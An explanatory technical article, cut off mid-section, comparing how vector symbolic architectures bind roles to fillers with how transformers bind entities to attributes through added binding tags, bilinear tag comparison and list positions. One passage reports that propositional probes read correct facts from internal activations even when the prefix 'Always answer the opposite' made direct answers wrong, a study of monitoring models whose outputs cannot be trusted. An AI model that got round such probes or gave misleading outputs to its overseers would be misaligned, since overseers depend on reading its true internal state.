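# Do Transformers Bind Information the Way Vector Symbolic Architectures Do?

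## The binding problem and how engineered systems solve it

Binding means recording which items belong together, such as which colour goes with which shape, or which noun is the subject of which verb. A digital computer does this with addresses and brackets. A neural network has only vectors, lists of numbers that stand for the activity of many units at once, and cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s about how it could bind items without addresses or brackets. One answer is a family of designed systems called vector symbolic architectures (VSAs), which join pairs of vectors with a kind of multiplication, add the products together, and later undo the multiplication to get the parts back.

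Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have no built-in binding operation, yet after learning from text they mostly keep adjectives with the right nouns. They may have learned something like the multiplication used in engineered systems, or they may bind information in a quite different way. To tell which, we need to know exactly what the engineered operations do and where they fail.

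### Two scenes with the same sum

Picture a red square and a blue circle, and then a red circle and a blue square. Suppose a system has one vector for each of the four words and represents a scene by adding the vectors of everything in it. Storing several vectors in one by adding them goes by the name of superposition. (Interpretability researchers also use the word for packing more features into a vector than it has dimensions, which is a related but different idea.) The trouble is immediate:

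red + square + blue + circle = red + circle + blue + square

A sum doesn't depend on order, so the two scenes get the same vector, and no later computation can distinguish them. Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021) call this by the field's old name, the "superposition catastrophe", in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*.

A sum of vectors is a decent record of which items are present, but it doesn't record which items go together. *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (Gallant and Okaywe, 2013) gives the example of six random vectors of 1,000 entries, each entry +1 or −1. The dot product of their sum with the vector for "girl" (the total after multiplying matching entries) is near 1,000 if "girl" is one of the six and near 0 if it isn't. But "The smart girl saw the gray elephant" gets the same vector as "The smart elephant saw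 the gray girl", because both sums contain the same words.

*Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience* (Gayler, 2004) uses red squares and blue circles to introduce a much larger case of the binding problem, which the linguist Ray Jackendoff had posed to theories of the brain. Jackendoff's example sentence was "The little star's beside a big star". By Gayler's informal count, a full description of its sound, grammar and meaning involves about 130 tokens and 160 relations between them. Most of them are in combinations the listener has never met before and has to assemble in the time it takes to hear the sentence.

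The brute-force solution is to give every combination its own vector, with one for red-square, another for red-circle, and so on. A hundred colours and a hundred shapes then need 10,000 vectors, and nothing about the vector for red-square connects it to the vector for red-circle. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, think natural language would require far too many vectors, because it has many grammatical slots and many possible words for each. The engineered schemes instead build the vector for a combination from the vectors for its parts.

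### What a transformer has to work with

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each. This vector is the token's residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. "Red" and "square" therefore start out in separate vectors, so the binding problem doesn't arise at that stage. It arises later, when the model has to move information between tokens. To continue "the square is", for example, the model has to bring the right colour from one token to another. The problem also arises where a single vector comes to represent a whole sentence, because that vector then holds all the sentence's parts.

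Attention is the part of the network that moves information between tokens. A unit of attention, called a head, multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that token. The head takes the dot product of token *i*'s query with the key of every token *j* it may look at (in a model that writes from left to right, token *i* itself and the earlier ones). It scales these scores and turns them into positive weights α_ij that sum to one. Then it updates token *i*:

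x_i ← x_i + W_O · Σ_j α_ij v_j

where v_j is the value at token *j* and W_O is one more learned matrix. Queries and keys settle where the information comes from; values settle what arrives. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each token's vector on its own.

Researchers commonly use two methods to find out what such a vector holds. A linear probe is a classifier of the form Wh + b, trained to read some property, such as the colour of the square, from an internal vector h. If the probe does well, a linear map can extract the property from h, though the model itself may never do so. Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. The researcher runs the model on "a red square and a blue circle", runs it again on "a blue square and a red circle", copies one internal vector from the second run into the first, and checks the output. If the model now continues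 "the square is" with "blue", the copied vector carries information that the model uses.

### The tensor product

The tensor product representation (TPR) is the ancestor of the engineered schemes. Smolensky (1987) described it at a conference, and *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) gave the full account, presenting it as a general way for a network to hold pairs of variables and values. The variables are now usually called roles and the values fillers. A role is a place in a structure, such as "subject" or "second item", and a filler is the content that occupies it. In the running example, the shape can serve as the role and the colour as the filler, so describing a scene means giving the colour of the square and the colour of the circle.

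To bind filler f to role r, take the outer product f⊗r, which is the table of every entry of f times every entry of r. To represent a whole structure, add the tables:

T = Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i

Unbinding recovers a filler from T, given its role. It requires a second set of vectors, called dual or unbinding vectors, chosen so that u_i·r_j equals 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Multiplying T by u_j eliminates every term of the sum except the one with role j, which leaves f_j.

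Small numbers make this concrete. Let red = (1,0) and blue = (0,1), and let square = (1,0) and circle = (1,1). Colours and shapes occupy separate spaces, so it does no harm that red and square happen to have the same entries. For the red square and blue circle,

red⊗square = [[1,0],[0,0]] and blue⊗circle = [[0,0],[1,1]], so T = [[1,0],[1,1]].

The swapped scene gives [[1,1],[1,0]], a different table, so the two scenes no longer collide. The dual vectors are u_square = (1,−1) and u_circle = (0,1). As a check, u_square·square = 1 and u_square·circle = 1 − 1 = 0. Now unbind:

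T·u_square = (1·1 + 0·(−1), 1·1 + 1·(−1)) = (1,0), which is red.

T·u_circle = (0,1), which is blue.

Both answers are exact, even though both pairs sit in the same table.

The dual vectors, the u's, are the rows of the inverse of the matrix whose columns are the roles. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) gives the same method for finding the role when the filler is known. A shortcut is to multiply T by the role vector itself, without computing the inverse. In the example, this gives T·square = (1,1), which is red plus blue, because the vectors for square and circle overlap, which adds the circle's colour to the answer. If the roles are at right angles and have length one, each role is its own dual vector and the shortcut is exact. If the roles overlap only slightly, the error can be small enough to accept, and *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) reports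 that the shortcut is accurate enough for its purposes.

Exact recovery requires the roles to be linearly independent, meaning that no role is a weighted sum of the others. In two dimensions, at most two roles can be linearly independent. If we add triangle = (0,1) to the example, circle equals square plus triangle. The only vector that returns 1 for the square and 0 for the circle is still (1,−1), but it returns −1 for the triangle. If the scene also contains a green triangle, a query for the square's colour therefore returns red minus green.

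The larger drawback is the size of the result. Binding a filler of 100 numbers to a role of 100 numbers gives a table of 10,000. Binding that table to a role in a larger structure gives a million entries, and each further level of nesting multiplies the size by 100. Gayler called implementations of the tensor product "thoroughly impractical" for this reason.

### Keeping the width fixed

VSAs in the narrower sense keep a bound pair at the width of a single item. (Whether the tensor product itself counts as a VSA depends, as Kleyko and colleagues remark, on whether one makes fixed width part of the definition.) Most of the well-known schemes do it by compressing the outer product. Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, write the whole class in one formula:

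c_k = Σ_i Σ_j P_ijk a_i b_j

Each entry of the bound vector c is a weighted sum of products of one entry of a with one entry of b, and the fixed weights P determine which products go where. If every product gets its own entry, the result is the tensor product. If some products share an entry or are dropped, the result is smaller. *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing* (2023) states more generally that a linear map can produce any other bound representation from the tensor product. This holds for operations that are linear in each of their two inputs, including the four fixed-width schemes below.

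Circular convolution came first among them. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, bound two vectors of n entries by

t_j = Σ_k c_k x_(j−k)

with the subscripts wrapping round at n. This amounts to summing the outer product along its wrapped diagonals, n sums in all. Plate named the scheme holographic reduced representations (HRR). To unbind, one uses circular correlation:

y_j = Σ_k c_k t_(k+j)

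It is not obvious why this should return x, but three entries are enough to see it. Writing out the first entry of the answer gives

y_0 = x_0(c_0² + c_1² + c_2²) + (x_1 + x_2)(c_0c_1 + c_1c_2 + c_2c_0)

Plate draws the entries of every vector at random with mean 0 and variance 1/n. The sum of squares is then close to 1 and the cross-products average out to 0, so y_0 is x_0 plus noise. The noise on each entry has a variance of about 1/n, as large as the variance of the entry being recovered. Hiratani and Sompolinsky measure error on a scale where a blank answer scores 1, and HRR scores 1/2 with only one pair stored. They also used a computer to search for better weights P at the same width, and the lowest error they found was 1/5.

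HRR still works because the noise points in a random direction. In a space of several hundred dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so the noisy answer remains much closer to the correct item than to any other.

Convolution has an exact inverse. A Fourier transform turns each vector into complex numbers, each with a magnitude and an angle, and turns convolution into entry-by-entry multiplication. The exact inverse subtracts the angle and divides by the magnitude. Correlation also subtracts the angle, but it multiplies by the magnitude instead of dividing. Plate still preferred correlation because dividing by magnitudes close to zero amplifies noise. His phasor form of HRR avoids this problem by setting every magnitude to one, so each entry is just an angle. Binding adds angles and unbinding subtracts them, which makes the inverse both exact and stable.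 *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations* (Ganesan, Gao et al., 2021) applies the same constraint to ordinary HRR vectors by setting their Fourier magnitudes to one. Without the constraint, queries had trouble with more than about ten pairs in one vector, and adding it allowed queries on sums of up to a hundred times as many.

The elementwise product, which Gayler used in a scheme named Multiply-Add-Permute (MAP), is simpler still. It keeps the diagonal of the outer product and discards the rest. If every entry is +1 or −1, each vector is its own inverse, since both 1·1 and (−1)·(−1) are 1, so multiplying by the role a second time gives back the filler exactly. This no longer holds with real-valued entries, since multiplying twice by 0.5, for example, shrinks an entry to a quarter of its value. Dividing by the role instead recovers the filler, but role entries near zero cause the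 same kind of blow-up as in HRR. *A Walsh Hadamard Derived Linear Vector Symbolic Architecture* (Alam, Oberle and colleagues, 2024) uses division and draws vector entries from two clusters on either side of zero so that few are close to it.

Matrix binding works a little differently, in that the role is a matrix and not a vector. Gallant and Okaywe called their version Matrix Binding of Additive Terms (MBAT). A scene becomes

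M_square · red + M_circle · blue

and one unbinds with the inverse matrix. If the matrix is orthonormal (it rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them), the inverse is just the transpose and the recovery from one pair is exact. Gallant and Okaywe mostly did without inverses. To check whether red fills the role of square, they would compute M_square·red and take its dot product with the stored vector, which is enough for recognition.

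With the role held fixed, all of these schemes are forms of matrix binding. Multiplying entry by entry by the vector for square is the same as applying a matrix with that vector on its diagonal, and convolution corresponds to a matrix whose rows are shifted copies of one another. An attention head in a transformer also applies a matrix to another token's vector, then adds the result to the current token's vector. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) draw this parallel in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* and list where it fails. Transformers have nonlinear steps, nothing guarantees that the matrices of different heads are nearly orthogonal to each other, and the matrix of a single head has low rank. A low-rank matrix sends many inputs to the same output, so it has no inverse on the full space. At most, one could undo it for fillers in the part of the space it preserves.

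### Noise, and the memory that removes it

An exact inverse for one pair does not give exact recovery from a sum. The elementwise product shows this with four entries. Take

red = (1,1,−1,−1), blue = (1,−1,1,−1), square = (1,1,1,−1), circle = (1,1,−1,1).

Then red∗square = (1,1,−1,1) and blue∗circle = (1,−1,−1,−1), and their sum is s = (2,0,−2,0). Multiplying s by square to find the colour of the square gives (2,0,−2,0). This is red plus an unwanted term, blue∗circle∗square = (1,−1,−1,1), so it equals neither red nor blue.

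The system therefore has to compare (2,0,−2,0) with each stored item. The dot product with red is 4 and with blue is 0, so the system returns red. The component that matches a noisy answer against a list of known items and returns the nearest is called a clean-up memory. Plate treated it as a necessary part of the system.

The retrieved vector drifts further from the true filler as the number of pairs grows. Alam and colleagues show that, in their scheme, the cosine similarity between the two falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs. The four-entry example has two pairs, so the similarity is 4/(2√8) = 1/√2, or about 0.71.

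No inverse can remove this noise in general, because n numbers cannot hold several arbitrary lists of n numbers each. Plate explains that the sum stores its contents with very poor fidelity, enough to recognise them but too little to rebuild them. Recognition takes little information. Picking out one item among 1,024 takes ten bits, so three pairs of items take at most sixty, and Plate found that a vector of 512 entries holds them comfortably. However, recovery only works if there is a list of known items to compare the result against. Anything not on the list counts as noise, and if the unwanted term happened to resemble a listed item, the memory could return that item with no sign of an error.

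Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020), in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, measured how wide the vectors need to be. They bound random vectors into pairs, summed fifteen pairs, and tried to recover every member with a clean-up memory of 1,000 items. The last column of the table gives the number of vector entries they needed for almost error-free recovery.

| Scheme | Binding | Unbinding | Exact for one pair? | Width of result | Entries for 15 pairs |
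|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | outer product | multiply by dual vector | yes; from a sum too, if roles are linearly independent | filler width × role width | not tested |
| HRR | circular convolution | circular correlation | no | unchanged | 520 |
| HRR, phasor form | add angles | subtract angles | yes | unchanged | 340 |
| MAP, entries ±1 | elementwise product | same product again | yes | unchanged | 780 |
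| MAP, real entries | elementwise product | same product again | no | unchanged | 620 |
| MBAT | apply the role's matrix | apply the inverse matrix | yes, if the matrix has an inverse | unchanged | 570 |

The last column does not rank the schemes by memory, because a ±1 entry takes one bit and an angle takes many. It does show that an exact inverse helps surprisingly little here. MAP with ±1 entries inverts perfectly but needs the widest vectors, while HRR, with its crude inverse, needs only 520 entries. Schlegel and colleagues also ran the test with fifteen single vectors, summed without any binding. HRR then needed 510 entries, its phasor form 330 and MBAT 510. For these schemes, then, binding adds only a little to the width that summing already requires.

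Gallant and Okaywe worked out how wide the vectors must be as more of them are added together. The required width grows in proportion to the number of vectors in the sum, but only logarithmically with the number of other items the system must distinguish them from. For 20 summed vectors and 1,000 others, 899 entries are enough to avoid any error at least 98 per cent of the time. For 1,000 summed vectors and a million others, they estimate that 90,000 entries are needed.

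All this assumes that fillers can point in any direction. If they use only a few dimensions, there may be enough left over to keep bindings separate. Suppose every colour lies in a ten-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional space. Suitable matrices can then move the square's colour into one set of ten dimensions and the circle's colour into another, and a linear map can recover both without noise. This is a tensor product stored in a wider vector. Language models could do this, since their residual streams have thousands of dimensions, so we shouldn't expect every learned scheme to be noisy.

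### Two squares in one scene

The running example has been kind so far, because each shape appears once. Let the scene hold a red square and a blue square. With shape as the role, the sum is

red∗square + blue∗square = (red + blue)∗square

If a scene contains a red square and a blue square, unbinding returns red plus blue, but the same vector would also describe a single square that is both red and blue. Gayler's example is a little star and a red star, which get the same encoding as one little red star. The choice of roles causes this ambiguity, which also occurs with the tensor product.

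The repair is to give each object a label and bind twice:

object1∗(colour∗red + shape∗square) + object2∗(colour∗blue + shape∗square)

The question "what colour is object 1?" can now be answered by unbinding object1 and then unbinding colour. But the scheme has to accept a bound result as an input to further binding. Fixed width helps because the result of each operation is the right size for the next one, which is the reason Plate gives for using circular convolution. The algebra does not specify where the labels come from. Gayler proposed computing each label from the object's own contents, by shuffling the entries of its vector in a fixed way. Two objects with identical contents then get identical labels and become indistinguishable. Gayler thought this quite reasonable, but it is less reasonable for a system that has to count two identical red squares.

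Bound vectors also allow some computations without unpacking. Suppose one scene is red∗square + blue∗circle and another is green∗square + yellow∗circle, where each colour and shape is a vector with entries of ±1. When the two scene vectors are multiplied, the two copies of square cancel, as do the two copies of circle, leaving red∗green + blue∗yellow plus noise. Multiplying that by red gives a vector close to green, the colour that has the same role in the second scene as red has in the first. Schlegel and colleagues discuss the best-known version of this trick, in which Pentti Kanerva, one of the field's founders, asks for "the dollar of Mexico" and gets the peso. The trick depends on each vector being its own inverse. HRR requires two steps, first finding the dollar's role and then finding what fills that role in Mexico.

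Adding the role to the filler is a much simpler operation that also has a perfect inverse, since subtracting the role recovers the filler. Hiratani and Sompolinsky point out that this loses nothing as long as there is only one pair. With two pairs, the superposition catastrophe recurs, because subtracting square from red + square + blue + circle leaves red + blue + circle. But a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so an added label can work well there even if it would be useless in a shared sum.

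### Five tests

Invertibility alone is therefore a poor criterion for binding. The strengths and failures of the engineered schemes suggest five questions to ask about any candidate binding mechanism, whether designed or learned.

1. Does the scheme keep pairs apart when one vector holds their sum? Plain addition does not. A mechanism that leaves each pair in a token vector of its own never faces the difficulty, so its success says nothing about what would happen in a shared vector.

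2. Can one recover the filler, given the role? Recovery may be exact, as with dual vectors, or good enough for a clean-up memory to finish the job. A linear probe can give evidence on this, because unbinding a tensor product is itself a linear map.

3. Does the same operation work for fillers never seen in that role? Gayler describes elementwise binding as "oblivious to the novelty or familiarity" of what it binds. A lookup table with one arbitrary vector for each colour–shape pair keeps its pairs apart and lets one read off the colour, yet it has nothing to offer for a pair that is not in the table.

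4. Can one bind a bound result again? Nested phrases and scenes with two squares both call for it. The tensor product allows it at a steep price in width, and the fixed-width schemes allow it at the price of more noise.

5. Does the system itself carry out the operation and its inverse? In a VSA the designer's circuit does both, though even there Gayler conceded in 2004 that no existing architecture could work out from its input alone what to bind with what. For a trained model the evidence is harder to get. A researcher who fits role vectors, computes their duals and recovers the right colour has shown that the vector permits unbinding. Activation patching can go further and show that the model's output depends on the information. To show that the model unbinds, one would have to find the step in its own layers that takes a bound vector and a role and produces the filler.

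## Tags added to token vectors

A transformer keeps "red" and "square" in separate vectors, so it could record that they belong together by putting the same mark on both, without multiplying the vectors. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that language models do roughly this, and that the mark is a vector the model adds to the vectors of both tokens. The paper calls the mark a binding ID vector, which we can shorten to "binding tag".

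### Matching tags

Most of their experiments use short prompts that place one person in the capital of one country and a second person in the capital of another. Alice might live in the capital of France and Bob in that of Thailand, and the question is then which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to connect Bob with Thailand and also recall the capital. Feng and Steinhardt call the names entities and the countries attributes, and they write the vectors for pair number k as

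entity: f_E(e) + b_E(k)

attribute: f_A(a) + b_A(k)

with k counting from 0. The f terms hold the content, such as "Bob" or "Thailand". The b terms are the tags, and they depend only on k, so any name in the second pair gets b_E(1), whoever it is. The name's tag and the country's tag needn't be the same vector. The model only has to recognise them as partners, like the two halves of a cloakroom ticket.

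To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the tag on the earlier "Bob" and the country whose tag has the same number, then uses the content of that country's vector. In "a red square and a blue circle", red and square would carry the two versions of tag 0, and blue and circle the two versions of tag 1, so the model would never have to combine red with square.

### Transplanting token vectors

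Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on Meta's language model LLaMA-30b, using activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts with different names and countries, then copied one token's vectors at every layer from the second run into the first. They kept the other context tokens' vectors at their original values, so the change could affect only how the model processed the question.

Suppose the second prompt puts Carol in Peru and Dan in Japan. If the account is right, the vector for Peru contains "Peru" and tag 0, and nothing about Carol. Copying it over the vector for France should then make the model place Alice in Lima and leave Bob in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability, and they found it in the model's answers. When they replaced both the name and the country of a pair, the model answered questions about the new name with the new country's capital,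 but its answers about the old name were close to an even guess. This result counts against a scheme in which the vector for France also holds a copy of "Alice", since the copied country vector came from a prompt that didn't mention Alice.

Feng and Steinhardt also tested position independence, because a model might find Bob's country simply by using its closeness to Bob's name. LLaMA applies rotary position embeddings inside each attention layer and doesn't store them in the residual stream, so an experimenter can change a token's apparent position without changing its vector. When Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the positions of the two names, the answers hardly changed. When they moved the countries, the answers gradually shifted toward whichever country came later, regardless of whose it was. They treat this shift as a bias and correct for it by subtracting each answer's median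 log probability. The accuracies below include the correction.

They also argue, informally, that the two properties rule out any other mechanism. Factorizability means that a token's vector works as a function of its content and its pair number, so if location doesn't determine the match, the pair number must. But this argument doesn't show that the model adds the tag to the content, because a model that multiplied the two entry by entry would also pass both tests.

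The position test covers how the model reads existing tags, but not how it assigns them. In all of the 2023 tasks, the first name goes with the first country and the second name with the second country, even in a variant that lists both names before both countries ("Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively"). Tag 1 might therefore mean "belongs with Bob" or just "second".

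### Swapping the tags themselves

To test addition directly, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the vectors of the second country over 500 prompts and subtracted the average for the first country. The particular countries average out, leaving an estimate of b_A(1) − b_A(0). They added this difference to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the tags without changing the contents. They then did the same for the names. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer the original text supports, for questions about the first name and then the second.

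| Change | Estimated tag differences | Random vectors of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 / 1.00 | – |
| exchange the countries' tags | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| exchange the names' tags | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| exchange both | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 1.00 |

With two possible answers, a damaged model would score about 0.5. Scores near zero mean the model reliably gave the other person's city. The bottom row is also a good check, because it shows that two exchanges cancel, as they should.

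This is decent evidence that the model adds the tag to the content. If it multiplied them, the right correction would differ from country to country, and with the random vectors of a VSA the average correction would be near zero. But one averaged vector worked for nearly every country. The model may also use a content-specific part in addition to the tag, but it doesn't need one to produce these answers.

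Editing the tags also affected a longer inference. In one test the prompt listed where two people live, followed by statements such as "the person living in Paris likes tan" and a question about one person's favourite colour. LLaMA-65b answered 73 to 79 per cent of these questions correctly. Exchanging the tags on one side reduced this to 24 to 28 per cent, and exchanging them on both sides restored it to 71 to 77 per cent. Another test used facts with three terms, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts. Samuel from Italy likes swimming." Exchanging tags worked almost perfectly, although the two facts share a country. A VSA that used the country as the role would mix up Carol's and Samuel's hobbies unless each object had its own label, which a tag that doesn't depend on content already provides.

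### Which vectors can serve as tags

In a VSA, almost any random vector can serve as a role, but fewer vectors work as learned tags. Using LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt first gave both pairs the same tag, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added new vectors to the two pairs, built from the tag differences measured in prompts with three pairs. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent when the two new tags were close together but recovered when they were far apart, even for combinations well outside the region spanned by the three original tags. So the tags seem to occupy a continuous subspace in which the model confuses nearby tags. Any such model must eventually run short of distinguishable tags, though the experiment doesn't establish the limit.

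Tags also transfer between tasks. In capitals prompts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between the tags with differences measured on other tasks. Accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own tags, and guessing gives 0.33.

- Tags from the variant that lists names first and countries second gave 0.87.
- Tags from a task about favourite foods gave 0.80, and tags from one about coloured shapes gave 0.71.
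- Tags from a task that pairs people with biographies gave only 0.47. A biography runs over many tokens, so there is no single vector from which to measure its tag.
- Random vectors gave 0.31, and adding nothing gave 0.30.

A tag measured on fruit also worked on countries, so it can't be a memorised code for particular pairs. The interventions worked better in larger models in both the LLaMA and Pythia families.

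### A task without tags

Feng and Steinhardt describe one exception in an appendix, which they call direct binding. The task is to classify a film review, with the answer options listed first, for example "C: Negative" on one line and "A: Positive" on the next. LLaMA-30b couldn't do the task in this order, so they used Tulu-13b, a model tuned to follow instructions. They prepared a second prompt with the two letters swapped, then copied over the ends of the lines.

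If the tag account is right, copying the vectors for "Negative" from one prompt to the other should change nothing, because the word comes first in both and its vector should hold the same word and tag in each. But copying just the vectors for "ative" and the whitespace after it switched the model's choice of letter almost completely, so those vectors must contain the letter itself.

Direct binding puts both items into one vector, and a VSA would use its multiplication operation to do this. But the experiment doesn't show how the items are combined. The vector holds only one letter and one option, so even plain addition would preserve the pairing.

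### What later work kept and changed

All of this work dates from 2023 and used very short prompts, which Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) point out in *Mixing Mechanisms* held only two or three pairs. In lists of twenty, they found that an index for the group's place in the list reliably controls the answer only near the beginning and the end. In the middle, models rely more on other signals, one of which retrieves an item by the word it was paired with. That is closer to direct binding than to tags, so the exception may be less unusual than it looked.

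The suspicion that tag 1 just means "second" also turned out to be largely right. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) extend earlier evidence for such an "ordering ID" to texts that state several facts about each entity. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, they could read two numbers from an attribute's vector, one for the entity and one for the relation. For example, if a text says where a table and a brush were manufactured and then where they were designed, the place where the brush was designed has the numbers 2 and 2, because the brush is the second entity and design is the second relation. The attributes form a rough grid when plotted along the two best directions. Shifting an attribute's vector across the grid changed how strongly the model predicted that attribute, while shifts in a random subspace had little or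 no effect.

We would expect a grid if the model adds an entity tag and a relation tag, but a grid doesn't prove that it does. Dai and colleagues chose directions that predict the two numbers, and the vectors could form a grid along those directions even if other directions held products of the two tags.

Similar tags may exist outside text. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) describes vision-language models that use an object's location in the picture as the index that links its features.

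Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied how models handle facts that change. In one prompt, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the model is then told to swap them. Patching experiments on Gemma and Llama models suggest that the model leaves the stored pairs alone, rather than rewriting the tags at the swap, and redirects the query when the question comes. Asked about Box R, it searches for Box S's old tag.

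### Why an added tag is not a VSA binding

Suppose that a model has to fit a whole scene into one vector, and does it by adding up the tagged vectors. For the red square and the blue circle, the sum is

(red + b_A(0)) + (square + b_E(0)) + (blue + b_A(1)) + (circle + b_E(1))

For the red circle and the blue square, it is

(red + b_A(0)) + (circle + b_E(0)) + (blue + b_A(1)) + (square + b_E(1))

Without the brackets, both lines contain the same eight vectors, so the sums are equal. Each sum still includes the tags but doesn't show what each tag was attached to. Wider tags wouldn't help. Multiplying all the colours by one matrix and all the shapes by another wouldn't help either, because applying a matrix to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results.

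The fault lies in the addition, and a multiplied tag would survive. With two tag vectors t_0 and t_1 and the elementwise product, the scenes become

t_0∗(red + square) + t_1∗(blue + circle)

t_0∗(red + circle) + t_1∗(blue + square)

and these differ by (t_0 − t_1)∗(square − circle), which is not zero for vectors chosen at random. A transformer could also save the pairing by passing each tagged token through a feed-forward network before summing, since a nonlinear step can respond to "red with tag 0" as a unit. That would be a further mechanism, though, and the tag experiments don't test for it.

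The scheme therefore fails the first of the five tests, which is whether pairs stay distinct when summed. It still works because each token keeps its own vector. Wattenberg and Viégas accordingly group binding tags with the shared identifiers that link database records, and treat VSAs separately.

At a single token, subtracting b_A(1) from Thailand's vector undoes the addition and leaves f_A(Thailand). In practice, Feng and Steinhardt could measure only differences between tags, so they could turn one tag into another but not remove it. The subtraction doesn't count as unbinding under the second test, because unbinding starts from Bob and returns Thailand, while the subtraction requires already having Thailand's vector. Subtracting Bob's tag from the sum of the whole scene wouldn't return Thailand either, because all the names and countries would remain. The model has to find the right token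 by matching. It can then read the content without subtracting anything, provided it reads along directions the tag doesn't use.

The scheme works very well on new fillers, as the third test requires. The same tag differences work for whatever names and countries the experimenters draw, and partly for fruit and shapes.

Adding a second tag from the same family to a token does not record how the tags nest, because f + b(0) + b(1) is the same vector whichever tag was meant as the inner one. To represent nesting, a model would need a separate family of tags for each level. The grid that Dai and colleagues found has two families, which is enough for a table of entities and relations. A phrase nested three levels deep would need more, and none of these experiments tested one.

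The interventions show that the model's answers depend on tags it added itself, which a linear probe could not establish. But they suggest that the model compares two tags, which is different from applying an inverse.

### Multiplying tags to compare them

The comparison itself may involve multiplication. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, looked for a matrix H such that

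b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(k′)

is large when k = k′ and small otherwise. An expression of this kind is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each tag while the other stays fixed.

They estimated H from the behaviour of Tulu-2-13b, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. First they moved the tags of two names to their midpoint, and did the same for two countries, so that the model could no longer match each person to the country they lived in. Then they added a small vector x on the names' side and y on the countries' side, and measured the probability of the correct answer. Changing x alone has no effect, because the countries still have identical tags. Restoring the match takes both x and y, so H is the mixed second derivative of that probability with respect to x and y.

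A singular value decomposition, H = USVᵀ, then picks out the directions that matter most. Fifty of the model's 5,120 dimensions were enough to exchange the bindings of any two names in a three-name prompt, although H came from prompts with two. The final similarity score for tokens s and t uses those fifty directions at layer 15:

d(s,t) = z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ z_t

Here z_s and z_t are the two tokens' vectors. The score uses U on both sides, not V, because Feng and colleagues suspect that names and countries have the same tag at layer 15 and that the country's tag changes in later layers.

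A propositional probe combines this score with ordinary linear probes. The linear probes find the names, countries, foods and occupations in a text, and the propositional probe then uses the score to assign each attribute to the name it matches best. It outputs a list of facts such as LivesIn(Greg, Peru). The probe got all six facts right in 97 per cent of texts filled in from a template, 55 per cent of texts that rewrote the same facts as stories, and 26 per cent of the stories in Spanish, where some of the linear probes were also weaker. Asking the model directly gave 100, 93 and 40 per cent on the same three sets. With a random fifty-dimensional subspace in place of the fitted one, the probe never got all six facts right.

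The probe was more useful when the model's answers were unreliable. When Feng and colleagues put "Always answer the opposite" in front of the template texts, direct questions recovered all six facts 7 per cent of the time, while the probe recovered them 98 per cent of the time. The token vectors evidently still contained the correct pairing.

However, with three names the score doesn't separate the second from the third very well, and it partly follows order. In one test, the text introduced Alice and Bob as friends, then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". The probe got both countries right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for independent random assignment and 0 per cent for matching purely by order. Most of its errors gave both countries to the same person, and forbidding this raised its accuracy to 76 per cent.

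Does the bilinear score make the scheme multiplicative after all? Written out,

z_sᵀ H z_t = Σ_i Σ_j H_ij z_s,i z_t,j

which is a weighted sum of the entries of an outer product. One entry of a bound vector in a VSA has exactly this form. But a VSA computes many such entries and stores them, so that it can later get one of the two vectors back from the other. The score is a single number, from which one can recover neither vector. It also multiplies one tag by another, where a VSA multiplies a role by a filler. And if any bilinear comparison counted as binding, every dot product would count, including the ones in a clean-up memory. The fairer description is that the model binds by addition and compares by multiplication.

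H is also a summary of the model's behaviour, and Feng and colleagues didn't locate it in any one layer. Attention is the obvious place to look, since the dot product of a query and a key is a bilinear function of two token vectors. Feng and Steinhardt speculated in 2023 that some heads compare tags this way, and more recent work is consistent with that. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates a subspace for order from a subspace for the word itself within queries and keys. Oh and Demberg edited the tag information inside the relevant heads, which redirected attention to a different object. The information was clear in both queries and keys in Gemma models, but mainly in the keys in Llama models.

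## List position as an index

A model can bind by counting. In "a red square and a blue circle", red is the first colour and blue the second, while square is the first shape and circle the second. To find the colour of the circle, the model looks up the circle's number, 2, and fetches colour number 2. The same numbers work for people and drinks or for objects and boxes. Counting gives the wrong answer when the two lists run in different orders, as with "the latter" and "the former".

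A VSA can store a list by binding each item to a vector for its position and adding the results. If a transformer also numbers the items in a list, those numbers are good candidates for learned roles, and we can ask whether the model combines them with the items in a similar way.

### Moving along the list

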